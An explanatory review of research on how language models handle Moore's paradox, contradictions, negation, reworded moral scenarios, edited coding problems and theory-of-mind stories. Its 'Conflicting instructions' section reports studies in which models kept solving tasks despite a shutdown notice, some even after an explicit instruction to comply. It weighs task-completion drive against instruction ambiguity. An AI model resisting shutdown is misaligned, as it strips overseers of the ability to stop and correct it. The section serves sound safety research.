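A conflict between two statements usually disappears when one of them is about what someone believes. "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe that it is" could be true if Robin hasn't looked outside. But it would be absurd for Robin to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942, and the puzzle they raise is now called Moore's paradox.

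The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), where B(p) means that the speaker believes p. It is true whenever it rains and the speaker doesn't believe it, so it isn't strictly a contradiction. Moore argued that it sounds like one because people who assert something imply that they believe it. Saying "it is raining" therefore implies B(p), which the rest of the sentence denies. Because the conflict depends on what the speaker believes while speaking, changing the tense removes it. "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" is an ordinary remark about a past mistake.

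Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used twelve models: eleven from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, which anyone can download, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model took the test with written-out reasoning off and on. The researchers chose 200 propositions about the present state of some object, such as "The side gate is closed", and put each into three sentences:

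- a Moorean sentence, ending "but I don't believe that"
- a coherent sentence, ending "but that's okay"
- a contradiction, ending "but it isn't"

The researchers asked the model to imagine that Robin sincerely made the statement and to judge whether it made sense. They averaged the answers over five wordings of the question so that the result would not depend on a single wording.

Every model except Haiku with reasoning accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People rank the sentences in the same order. Turning on reasoning made every family accept the Moorean sentence less often, but by very different amounts. With reasoning on, Qwen and Haiku rejected it, while K2 and Gemma still accepted it about half the time.

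A model could do well on this test just by memorising that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd. Zheng and colleagues therefore changed the wording but kept the situation the same. In three versions they paraphrased the second half, for example as "but I don't think it is". In two others they inserted harmless material between the halves, such as a clause about the back gate. No model family accepted the changed sentences more often than the original.

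A few individual models did accept paraphrases more often. K2 32B with reasoning accepted all of them more often. Haiku without reasoning and Gemma 31B more often accepted "but I don't think it is", possibly because they read it as "I think it isn't". That reading shouldn't make the sentence more acceptable, because "The gate is closed, but I think it isn't" is just as absurd.

The researchers also kept the words the same and changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. Her comment makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply believing it.

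Two controls used the same classroom. One was the coherent sentence, and the other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", a Moorean sentence that wasn't on the worksheet and should remain absurd.

| Change in acceptance in the classroom (percentage points) | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean sentence not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

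The classroom setting by itself therefore explains little of the increase with reasoning on, and perhaps a quarter to a third of it with reasoning off. The coherent sentence is the weaker control because models already accepted it more often than the others, so its acceptance had less room to rise. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence that wasn't on the worksheet had plenty of room to rise but barely changed. This is good evidence that most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

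### Do the models reason about the speaker?

A model might reach these judgements by working out what Robin could sensibly say in her situation, or by recalling that philosophers consider such sentences absurd. To distinguish these explanations, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a speaker chooses a sentence to suit her situation and a listener infers the situation from the sentence.

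They began with four situations. M stands for the Moorean sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

| Robin's situation | Is M literally true? | Can she sensibly say M? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining. She has evidence of rain and believes it. | No | No |
| It is raining. She has no evidence and no view. | Yes | No |
| It is raining. She has evidence of rain but believes it isn't raining. | Yes | Yes |
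| It isn't raining, and she knows it. She is reading "It is raining" aloud. | No | Yes |

A speaker who simply says what is true would get two of these wrong, because she would say M when she has no view and would never say it when reading aloud. The framework therefore needs rules about what a speaker may say. When reading aloud, Robin may say what is on the page, whether or not it is true. For assertions, the researchers compared an evidence rule (assert only what your evidence justifies) with a belief rule (assert only what you believe).

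Both rules stop Robin from saying M when she has no view. They differ when she has evidence of rain but believes it isn't raining. The paper's example is a person on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but still expects the glass to give way. The evidence rule allows that person to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", while the belief rule does not.

The speaker also prefers informative sentences, meaning those that are true in few situations. Let A(s, u) be 1 if the rules allow sentence u in situation s, and 0 if they don't. Let N(u) be the number of situations in which u is literally true. The probability that the speaker chooses u is then proportional to

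A(s, u) / N(u)

When Robin reads aloud, for example, she may say "It is raining", which is true in three of the four situations, or M, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says "It is raining" with probability 0.40 and M with probability 0.60.

The listener multiplies the speaker's probability of saying the sentence M in each situation by how likely that situation was beforehand. If the speaker would never say M in some situation, the product is zero, however likely the situation was. So a model that judges M by reasoning about its own idea of a speaker should never infer a situation in which that speaker wouldn't say M.

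The researchers asked all twelve models why Robin might have said each sentence, and grouped the answers into twelve situations, including the four above. In separate prompts, each model then rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in a particular situation, and how likely each situation was if Robin had said the sentence.

As speakers, most of the models followed the belief rule. In the skywalk case, they expected Robin to say that the skywalk was not safe, despite her evidence. All the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models except the smallest Qwen ruled out M in this case. But as listeners, the same models treated the skywalk case as a possible source of M.

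With reasoning off, the average listener accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations its own speaker had ruled out, depending on the family. With reasoning on, this rose to between 27% and 58%. The listener agreed with its speaker in every situation in only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The models' written-out reasoning gives some idea of what they do instead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled the steps in 1,741 of these texts. When the sentence had no context, 70% of the texts cited a rule, either by naming Moore's paradox or by stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. When the context made the sentence sensible, most texts read it another way, such as by taking the first half as a report of Robin's notes. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. In the skywalk case, the context made the sentence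 acceptable, but Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence in about half of its answers.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. The mismatch between speakers and listeners is good evidence that most of the models don't perform this particular calculation. The evidence for recall is weaker, because "sincere assertion implies belief" is a rule about speakers, and a model that applies it to Robin is reasoning about her, if only in a simple way. The researchers also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

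The method may exaggerate the mismatch too. The researchers rescaled each listener's ratings to add up to one, so a model that rated every situation unlikely could still appear to rate some of them as possible. They also ran the speaker-and-listener test only on models, so there is no human result to compare with. People who find the Moorean sentence absurd might also fail to match their own predictions about what speakers would say.

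### Signs of contradiction inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs that a model registers a contradiction before it answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a label, such as "contradictory", from the numbers at one layer.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, applied probes to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using 85 statements based on 17 philosophical and logical cases. Each case had a problematic statement, three rewordings of it and a similar statement without the problem. Some of the edits that remove the problem are very small. "This sentence is false" is a paradox because it is false if true and true if false. Replacing "This" with "The previous" removes the paradox by making the sentence refer to a different one.

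When Lee asked the model to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, it was right 55.3% of the time. It chose "paradox" for 58 of the 85 statements, including half of the 24 direct contradictions. It labelled only seven of the 17 coherent statements correctly, so it usually misjudged a statement even after the problem had been removed.

The probes did somewhat better than the model's own answers. At layer 18 of 34, a probe separated coherent statements from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's answers. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, and 0.5 is chance.) Lee always tested the probe on cases that did not appear in its training data in any wording. Classifiers that used only the statement's length or its words and letter sequences scored 0.54 or less, so obvious differences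 in wording probably don't explain the result.

A successful probe shows that the label can be predicted from the numbers, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may be detecting something else that correlates with the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), for example, probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy. But differences in task format explained the whole separation, and causal experiments found no link to how the model reasoned.

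Lee's study has a similar weakness. The controls were the only coherent statements, so something about how Lee wrote them could have helped the probe. Lee also did not alter the internal numbers to see whether the verdict changed, which would have tested whether the model uses them.

It is also unclear whether the probe detected impossibility or ordinary falsehood. "Paris is in Spain" is false but not contradictory, since Paris could have been in Spain. Lee distinguishes the two ideas, but none of the four labels covers statements that are false but possible. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study of a related distinction. Researchers compared the internal states that models including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 produced for pairs of sentences, such as one describing an improbable event and another describing an impossible one. According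 to the university, the models understand the real world on a basic level. But an event can be physically impossible without its description being contradictory, so the study didn't test logical contradiction.

Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, looked for a sign of contradiction in the probabilities that models assign to words. The surprisal of a word w after a context C is −log P(w | C), so an improbable word has a high surprisal. Their method has three steps:

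1. Put the two sentences into the frame "Since [first sentence], therefore [second sentence]".
2. Average the surprisal of the content words in the second sentence.
3. Call the pair a contradiction if the average is above a threshold, which the researchers set using separate SNLI examples.

Four open models with three to four billion parameters were tested on sets where guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy was between 61.5% and 64.3% on SNLI, between 54.2% and 72.5% on simple statements about which room a person was in, and between 83% and 100% on factual pairs such as "The capital of Malta is Valletta" followed by "The capital of Malta is Brasília".

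The factual pairs are a poor test of contradiction because the contradictory second sentence is also false. "Brasília" is an improbable ending to the sentence about Malta even when nothing comes before that sentence. With Qwen3-4B, the researchers got high accuracy on the capital-city pairs from the second sentence alone. Accuracy fell when they put the false sentence first and the true one second. The "since... therefore" frame reduced the drop, which suggests that surprisal reflects both the first sentence and what the model has learned about the world.

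Surprisal was least reliable when the contradiction depended on the word "not". "John is not in the kitchen" contradicts "John is in the kitchen", but Llama 3.2 gave "kitchen" in the second sentence a low surprisal. This is probably because a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again, and "not" does little to reduce that probability. Llama also rated "kitchen" as a likely continuation of "John is in the bedroom. John is in the". Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the resulting sentences were contradictory, it answered correctly. A low surprisal therefore doesn't mean that a model will miss the contradiction when asked.

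### Conflicting instructions

Instructions conflict when nobody could follow all of them. They can't strictly contradict each other, because they are neither true nor false. "Finish every task" and "allow yourself to be shut down" conflict if the shutdown comes before the last task is finished. Changing the first instruction to "Finish every task unless you are shut down" removes the conflict, because a model that is shut down early can then follow both.

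In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested this kind of conflict on thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad (2026) describes the design and main rates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

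With only this warning, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. The prompt had given them a task and had not told them to allow the shutdown, so they were not disobeying an instruction. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt said to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, and to 2% when the prompt said the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

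One explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous, so the models took finishing the problems to be their main goal and did not realise that the shutdown instruction came first. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports this explanation. Its analysis of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be the primary goal. Resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority.

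Thorstad also reports that, in the DeepMind team's tests on three leading models, resistance to shutdown disappeared when the prompt explained what the models had to do to comply. The same happened when the prompt said they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so the result is evidence against a survival drive.

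The other explanation is that the models are disposed to complete their task, and the clearer wording only suppressed this disposition. According to ScienceAlert, the Palisade team also attributes the behaviour to a drive to finish the task, not to a will to survive. The two teams therefore agree that the task matters more than survival, but they differ on whether resistance is mostly a misunderstanding or a tendency that can persist after an explicit instruction.

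Both explanations predict lower rates of resistance after clearer wording, so lower rates alone don't decide between them. The results for Grok 4 are more informative. Clarifying that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task already resolved the conflict, but it lowered the rate by only five percentage points. Stating that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction had the same implication for this task, yet it removed nearly all the resistance. If the only problem had been ambiguity about which instruction came first, the clarification should have worked almost as well. The large difference suggests that the strength of the wording mattered separately from its content. This doesn't rule out ambiguity, because it may have been unclear what complying required, and neither change in wording would have clarified that.

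The Palisade team also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt (the part of the input where developers usually put standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguity about which instruction has priority does not easily explain this, because developers generally intend the system prompt to have more authority.

Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. The study used a single task in which continuing would cause no significant harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. All the models that Thorstad and DeepMind name are also from 2025. Still, it matters in practice which explanation is right. Developers can correct an ambiguous prompt, but if the models are disposed to finish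 their tasks, the resistance could return whenever somebody leaves out the clarifying sentence.

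## One-word changes of meaning that models overlook

Models overlook changed words in ordinary text and code as well as in riddles. Researchers were already using natural language inference to look for this error before chatbots became popular.

In 2018, Glockner and colleagues made test pairs by replacing one word in a sentence, so that the right label depended only on how the old and new words were related. For example, "The valve is closed" entails "The valve is shut" but contradicts "The valve is open". Classifiers that did well on SNLI did much worse on these pairs, even though the sentences were simple. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues extended the idea to other tasks with contrast sets, in which experts made small changes to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. Models again scored lower than on the originals.

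NMoNLI, another inference test from 2020, replaces a word in a sentence that contains "not". The negation reverses the direction of the inference. "The crew is checking valves" entails "The crew is checking equipment". But "The crew is not checking valves" doesn't entail "The crew is not checking equipment", because the crew may be checking pumps. A classifier that ignores "not" gives such pairs the opposite of the correct label.

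In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained two older language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, on SNLI, and each got only 6% of the NMoNLI pairs right. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, scored 48.5% without any training for the task. The older models scored almost perfectly after training on examples from NMoNLI itself, so they were able to learn the pattern but had not learned it from SNLI.

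### Negation, from CondaQA to the models of 2026

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, built contrast sets from Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. Crowdworkers wrote three new versions of each passage, one that kept the meaning, one that changed what the negation applied to (its scope), and one that removed the negation. Some scope edits change only one word, while other edits change several. In one passage, a new emperor could not use his powers "until" he came of age. Changing "until" to "once" makes him lose his powers at the age when he should have gained them.

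The crowdworkers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implied and answered them for all four versions of the passage. The last four columns of the table show the share of questions that a model or person answered correctly for both the original and an edited version, or for all four versions.

| | Accuracy (%) | Original and paraphrase | Original and scope edit | Original and negation removed | All four |
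|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9 | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.3 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| text-davinci-002, with examples and written-out steps | 66.3 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 27.3 |
| text-davinci-002, with examples only | 60.9 | 63.9 | 36.4 | 34.0 | 20.3 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 47.8 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The program in the last row ignores the passage. It still gets more than half of the paraphrase pairs right, but only 9% of the pairs in which the negation disappears.

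UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best model in the study, often failed to change its answer when an edit changed the correct one. When it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was also correct for 91% of the scope edits that left the answer unchanged, but for only 63% of those that changed it. Removing the negation changed the correct answer in 1,080 pairs, and the model changed its answer in 43.5% of them.

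Writing out its reasoning steps helped OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mainly on edits that changed the meaning. Its scores rose by about 9 points for scope edits and 11 for removed negations, but by less than half a point for paraphrases.

Small models tested later on CondaQA show little progress. In Tan and Blanco's tests, Llama 3.2 3B answered 58.9% of the questions correctly and got all four versions right 14.8% of the time. Text-davinci-002, given no examples, had scored 54.0% and 16.3%. These results don't show how the large models of 2026, which have far more parameters, would perform.

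*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does include current models in its test of negation. The researchers inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any city except Madrid would be a sensible answer. They then counted how often a model's answer changed, using only the questions it had answered correctly before the edit.

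GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In all other cases, the models gave an answer that the negation had ruled out. These averages include two sets of picture questions, which were easier for both models. On the four text sets alone, they are about 42% and 55%.

A person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might also suspect a typing error and answer "Madrid". "What is never the capital of India?" is an even stranger question. The models may therefore have repeated some answers because they treated the new wording as a mistake, as with the edited riddles.

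Recall of famous facts can't explain all the repeated answers. Two of the text sets, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, contain questions about invented people, which the model has to answer from documents supplied with the question. Luna changed its answer on only 39% of the PhantomWiki questions and 32% of the SynthWorlds questions.

Yoon and colleagues also found that the six open models in their study repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they had been more confident in it, although a model that is sure of an answer should find it easier to rule out. The models also tended to favour one answer to negated questions, and were especially likely to fail when this was the answer they had to avoid. Among questions about capital cities, for example, a model that favours Paris is most likely to fail on the one about France.

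### Thirty moral scenarios, reworded

Changing one word can turn a cruel act into a harmless one. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at .95 with people's ratings (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this agreement depended on familiar wording. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios, keeping the words similar but changing the meaning. In one, changing a single letter turns cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" into cutting it off "to shave him".

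The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated only the original scenarios or only the reworded ones, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

The researchers gave the same instructions and some example ratings to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, and ran each query ten times. CENTAUR is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers claim it can predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

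| Change of wording | People, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closed the elevator on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner → key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
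| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's answer sheet on → notes about an exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

The last two rows show that GPT-4o-mini responded to some edits. Its rating moved more than people's did when the copied answer sheet was changed to notes. But its average rating stayed on the same side of zero for all 30 scenarios, while people's average rating switched between ethical and unethical for eight.

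| | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average shift (points) | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .89 | 0.75 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | .80 | 1.18 | .99 | .64 |
| CENTAUR | .83 | 1.25 | .99 | .61 |

The average shift is easier to interpret than the correlation between original and reworded ratings. That correlation would still be perfect if the rater responded to every edit by moving its rating exactly two points in the same direction. The near-perfect agreement on the original items is also less impressive than it looks, because most of those scenarios describe clearly good or clearly bad acts, and a model can get a high correlation just by sorting them into two groups.

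The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. After correction for multiple comparisons, the correlations of .80 for Llama and .83 for CENTAUR do not differ reliably from the .54 for people. Schröder and colleagues therefore ran another test on Llama and CENTAUR, predicting each reworded rating from the original one. Separate prediction lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a shared line, both for Llama (p = .007) and for CENTAUR (p = .003). This supports a real difference between people and these models, but it doesn't show that the models were undersensitive on any particular scenario.

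Charitable repair is a less likely explanation here than for the riddles, because the instructions said that some scenarios might contain surprising words or bizarre behaviour and that these were not errors. GPT-4o-mini still hardly changed its ratings. Schröder and colleagues did not run the test without this warning, so we can't tell whether it had any effect.

The rewordings are a weakness because some produce scenarios that are hard to rate. In one, a man stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and in another, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People disagreed about many of the new scenarios. The standard deviation of their ratings was above two points for 23 of the 30 reworded items, but for only three of the originals. An average near zero can therefore mean that people were divided rather than that they found the act neutral.

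People may have overlooked some of the edits too. In one scenario, helping a man in a wheelchair "cross a busy intersection" was changed to helping him "into a busy intersection". People still rated this fairly ethical on average (1.76), perhaps because many of them read it as helping him cross.

The study also has no paraphrase baseline, so some of the movement in Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings could be a response to the change in wording rather than the change in meaning. This matters less for GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings barely moved. All four models are based on systems released in 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the models people use now.

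### Swapped words in programming problems

Code seems to offer a cleaner test, because a computer can check whether a program does what the task requires. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with automatic tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4 replace one word at a time, such as "max" with "min", so that the old solution should no longer pass. Six models from 2025 then wrote programs for the edited problems: GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking.

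The researchers ran each program on the tests for the original problem. They counted a program that passed as a reuse of the old solution and one that failed as an adaptation to the new wording. By this count, 54% of the programs were adaptations.

A program can fail the original tests for reasons unrelated to the changed word. Suppose the original task is to find the largest number in a list, and the edit changes "largest" to "smallest". A program that finds the smallest number fails the old tests, but so does one that crashes or returns the wrong number because of a bug. Both programs are counted as adapted. Even before any edits, the models failed on about 8% to 15% of the problems. If the same share failed for unrelated reasons afterwards, the edits would account for only 39 to 46 of the 54 percentage points, and some of those failures could be unsuccessful attempts at the new task.

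The count can also overstate failures. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some word swaps may leave the old solution correct, and a model that rightly keeps it is then counted as having failed to adapt. The 54% figure also reflects more than single-word changes, because the swaps accumulated over up to ten steps and later versions of a problem could differ from the original in several places.

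Running each program on two sets of tests, one for the original task and one for the edited task, would solve most of this problem. A program that passes only the new tests solves the edited task, one that passes only the old tests reuses the old solution, and one that fails both is wrong. Ismailov and Asanova recommend grading against the edited task in future work.

They also tested whether the function's name made models more likely to reuse the old solution. LeetCode problems come with starter code in which the function often has a descriptive name, and the researchers replaced this name with the neutral word "solved". The share of programs that passed the original tests fell from 46% to 34%. Elsewhere the paper reports a difference of only 3 to 6 percentage points across the successive steps, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

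Even a drop of 12 points wouldn't prove that models read the problem more carefully without the name, because the name may also have helped them write working code. In another part of the study, the researchers deleted up to 90% of the words in a problem without giving it a new meaning. Hiding the name there still lowered the median pass rate from above 85% to 65%.

If the instructions now ask for the smallest number but the function is still called "findLargest", it isn't obvious which is wrong. A model that follows the name may have noticed the changed word and guessed that the user wants the largest number.

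Another set of edits replaced ordinary words with technical terms. One problem is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits changed "characters" to terms such as "phonemes" (speech sounds) and "morphemes" (the smallest meaningful parts of words). All six models still split the text at the spaces and counted the pieces. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a failure to adapt, but keeping the old program is at least defensible, because the number of pieces between spaces is the same whatever the pieces consist of.

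By the study's measure, reasoning models did not adapt more often than ordinary models. They passed the original tests 4 percentage points more often after the jargon edits and 1.6 points more often after the word swaps, though the second difference is too small to be reliable. A model can pass either because it overlooked the edit or because it wrote a competent program, so we can't tell from these results whether the written-out reasoning helped.

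### The transparent container

Adding the word "transparent" to a story can change what a character believes. Psychologists use stories about mistaken beliefs to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, the unexpected-contents task, in which a child sees a container whose label doesn't match its contents and has to say what another child who has never seen the container will think is inside.

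Michal Kosinski gave language models stories of this kind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". From results like this, Kosinski concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

In one story used to test theory of mind, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and can't see inside. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the bag to transparent plastic, added that you can see what is inside, and removed the sentence that says Sam can't. Sam should now know that the bag contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% as what Sam believes is inside. It also gave "chocolate" in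 three other versions where the label should no longer have convinced Sam.

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

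Ullman made similar changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he should think the cat is still in the basket. Ullman then replaced the containers with a glass chest and a transparent plastic box, so that John could see the cat. GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that he would think it was in the chest, and made the same error when the story said that he looked carefully around the room. In another version, the cat is "on" the containers instead of "in" them, and John looks around the room. GPT-3.5 still gave a 97% probability that he would think the cat was where he had left it.

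GPT-3.5 didn't fail on every question about the transparent bag. When the prompt was "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the model preferred "popcorn" (58%) to "chocolate" (36%). Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more probable answer, at 53%. The model could therefore give too little weight to a fact about the bag and too much to a space in the same prompt.

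Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The comparison is persuasive against the claim that GPT-3.5 could reason reliably about beliefs. But Ullman chose the stories to expose failures, and the effect of the double space shows that an accidental formatting change can alter a single probability. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the model would fail on ordinary stories.

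*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection. A model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may find it harder to infer that Sam can see the popcorn. It could fail because it lacks knowledge about materials, not because it can't reason about beliefs. This might explain some of the difficulty, but Ullman's story states outright that you can see what is inside. The objection also doesn't apply to the versions in which Sam can't read, hears about the popcorn from a friend or fills the bag herself. It is even weaker for newer models that process images as well as text.

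*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, published in January 2026, reuses these stories with new characters and objects and concludes, as its title states, that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks. Writing out steps also helped models with changes of meaning in CondaQA, but on the edited puzzles, thinking often led them back to the famous solution. The difference may be because a model can solve a false-belief story by tracking who has seen what, whereas a famous puzzle also leads it to recall the familiar solution.

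Some of the new stories have debatable answers. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is away. Adu then enters the room without knowing what happened, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. If he notices the aquarium first, the answer is the aquarium. But the story doesn't say that he looks around, so a model that answers "the bag" could be describing what he thinks as he enters.

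## Rewordings that keep the meaning but flip the verdict

The accidental double space that changed GPT-3.5's answer about the popcorn is an example of oversensitivity. Most tests of oversensitivity use paraphrases of questions with known answers, rather than stray spaces, because people phrase the same question in different ways.

### Paraphrased exam questions

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on school science questions from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark with an easier and a harder set. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options left in their original wording. Both models did worse on the paraphrases.

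| Model | Question set | Questions | Original wording (% right) | Paraphrase (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 300 | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 299 | 89 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 300 | 84 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 299 | 75 | 69 |

It's hard to say how much of this drop comes from wording. The automatic checks accepted any paraphrase that was long enough and not identical to the original, but didn't test whether it meant the same thing. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or lost information. A model that correctly answers a question altered in this way is still marked wrong. Some other errors apparently came from the strict answer format.

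*Same Question, Different Answers* is a better test because people and several automatic filters screened its paraphrases. It covers 13 models, the newest of which are GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family from 2025. They answered 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA, 989 school maths problems from GSM8K and 152 competition problems from MATH-500. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes in their answers.

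The researchers took a majority vote over all the wordings of a question and compared it with the verdict on the original wording. They counted a mismatch whenever the two differed. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Question set | Original wording (% right) | Majority vote (% right) | Mismatches (%) | Questions with more than one verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
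| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, but the vote differed from the original verdict on about one question in seven. About as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong.

Not every mismatch is a change between right and wrong. On the two factual sets, the graders labelled answers correct, incorrect or not attempted. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 0.0% of the SimpleQA questions right, both on the original wording and by majority vote, but had a mismatch rate of 9.1%. Nearly all of those mismatches must be between answering wrongly and declining to answer. The rates for the maths sets are easier to interpret.

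Taking a vote over several wordings rarely improved accuracy. Across the 52 combinations of model and question set, the vote was more accurate than the original wording in eight and less accurate in 39. A vote can only remove errors that occur on a minority of wordings, and the models tended to do slightly better on the original wording than on the paraphrases.

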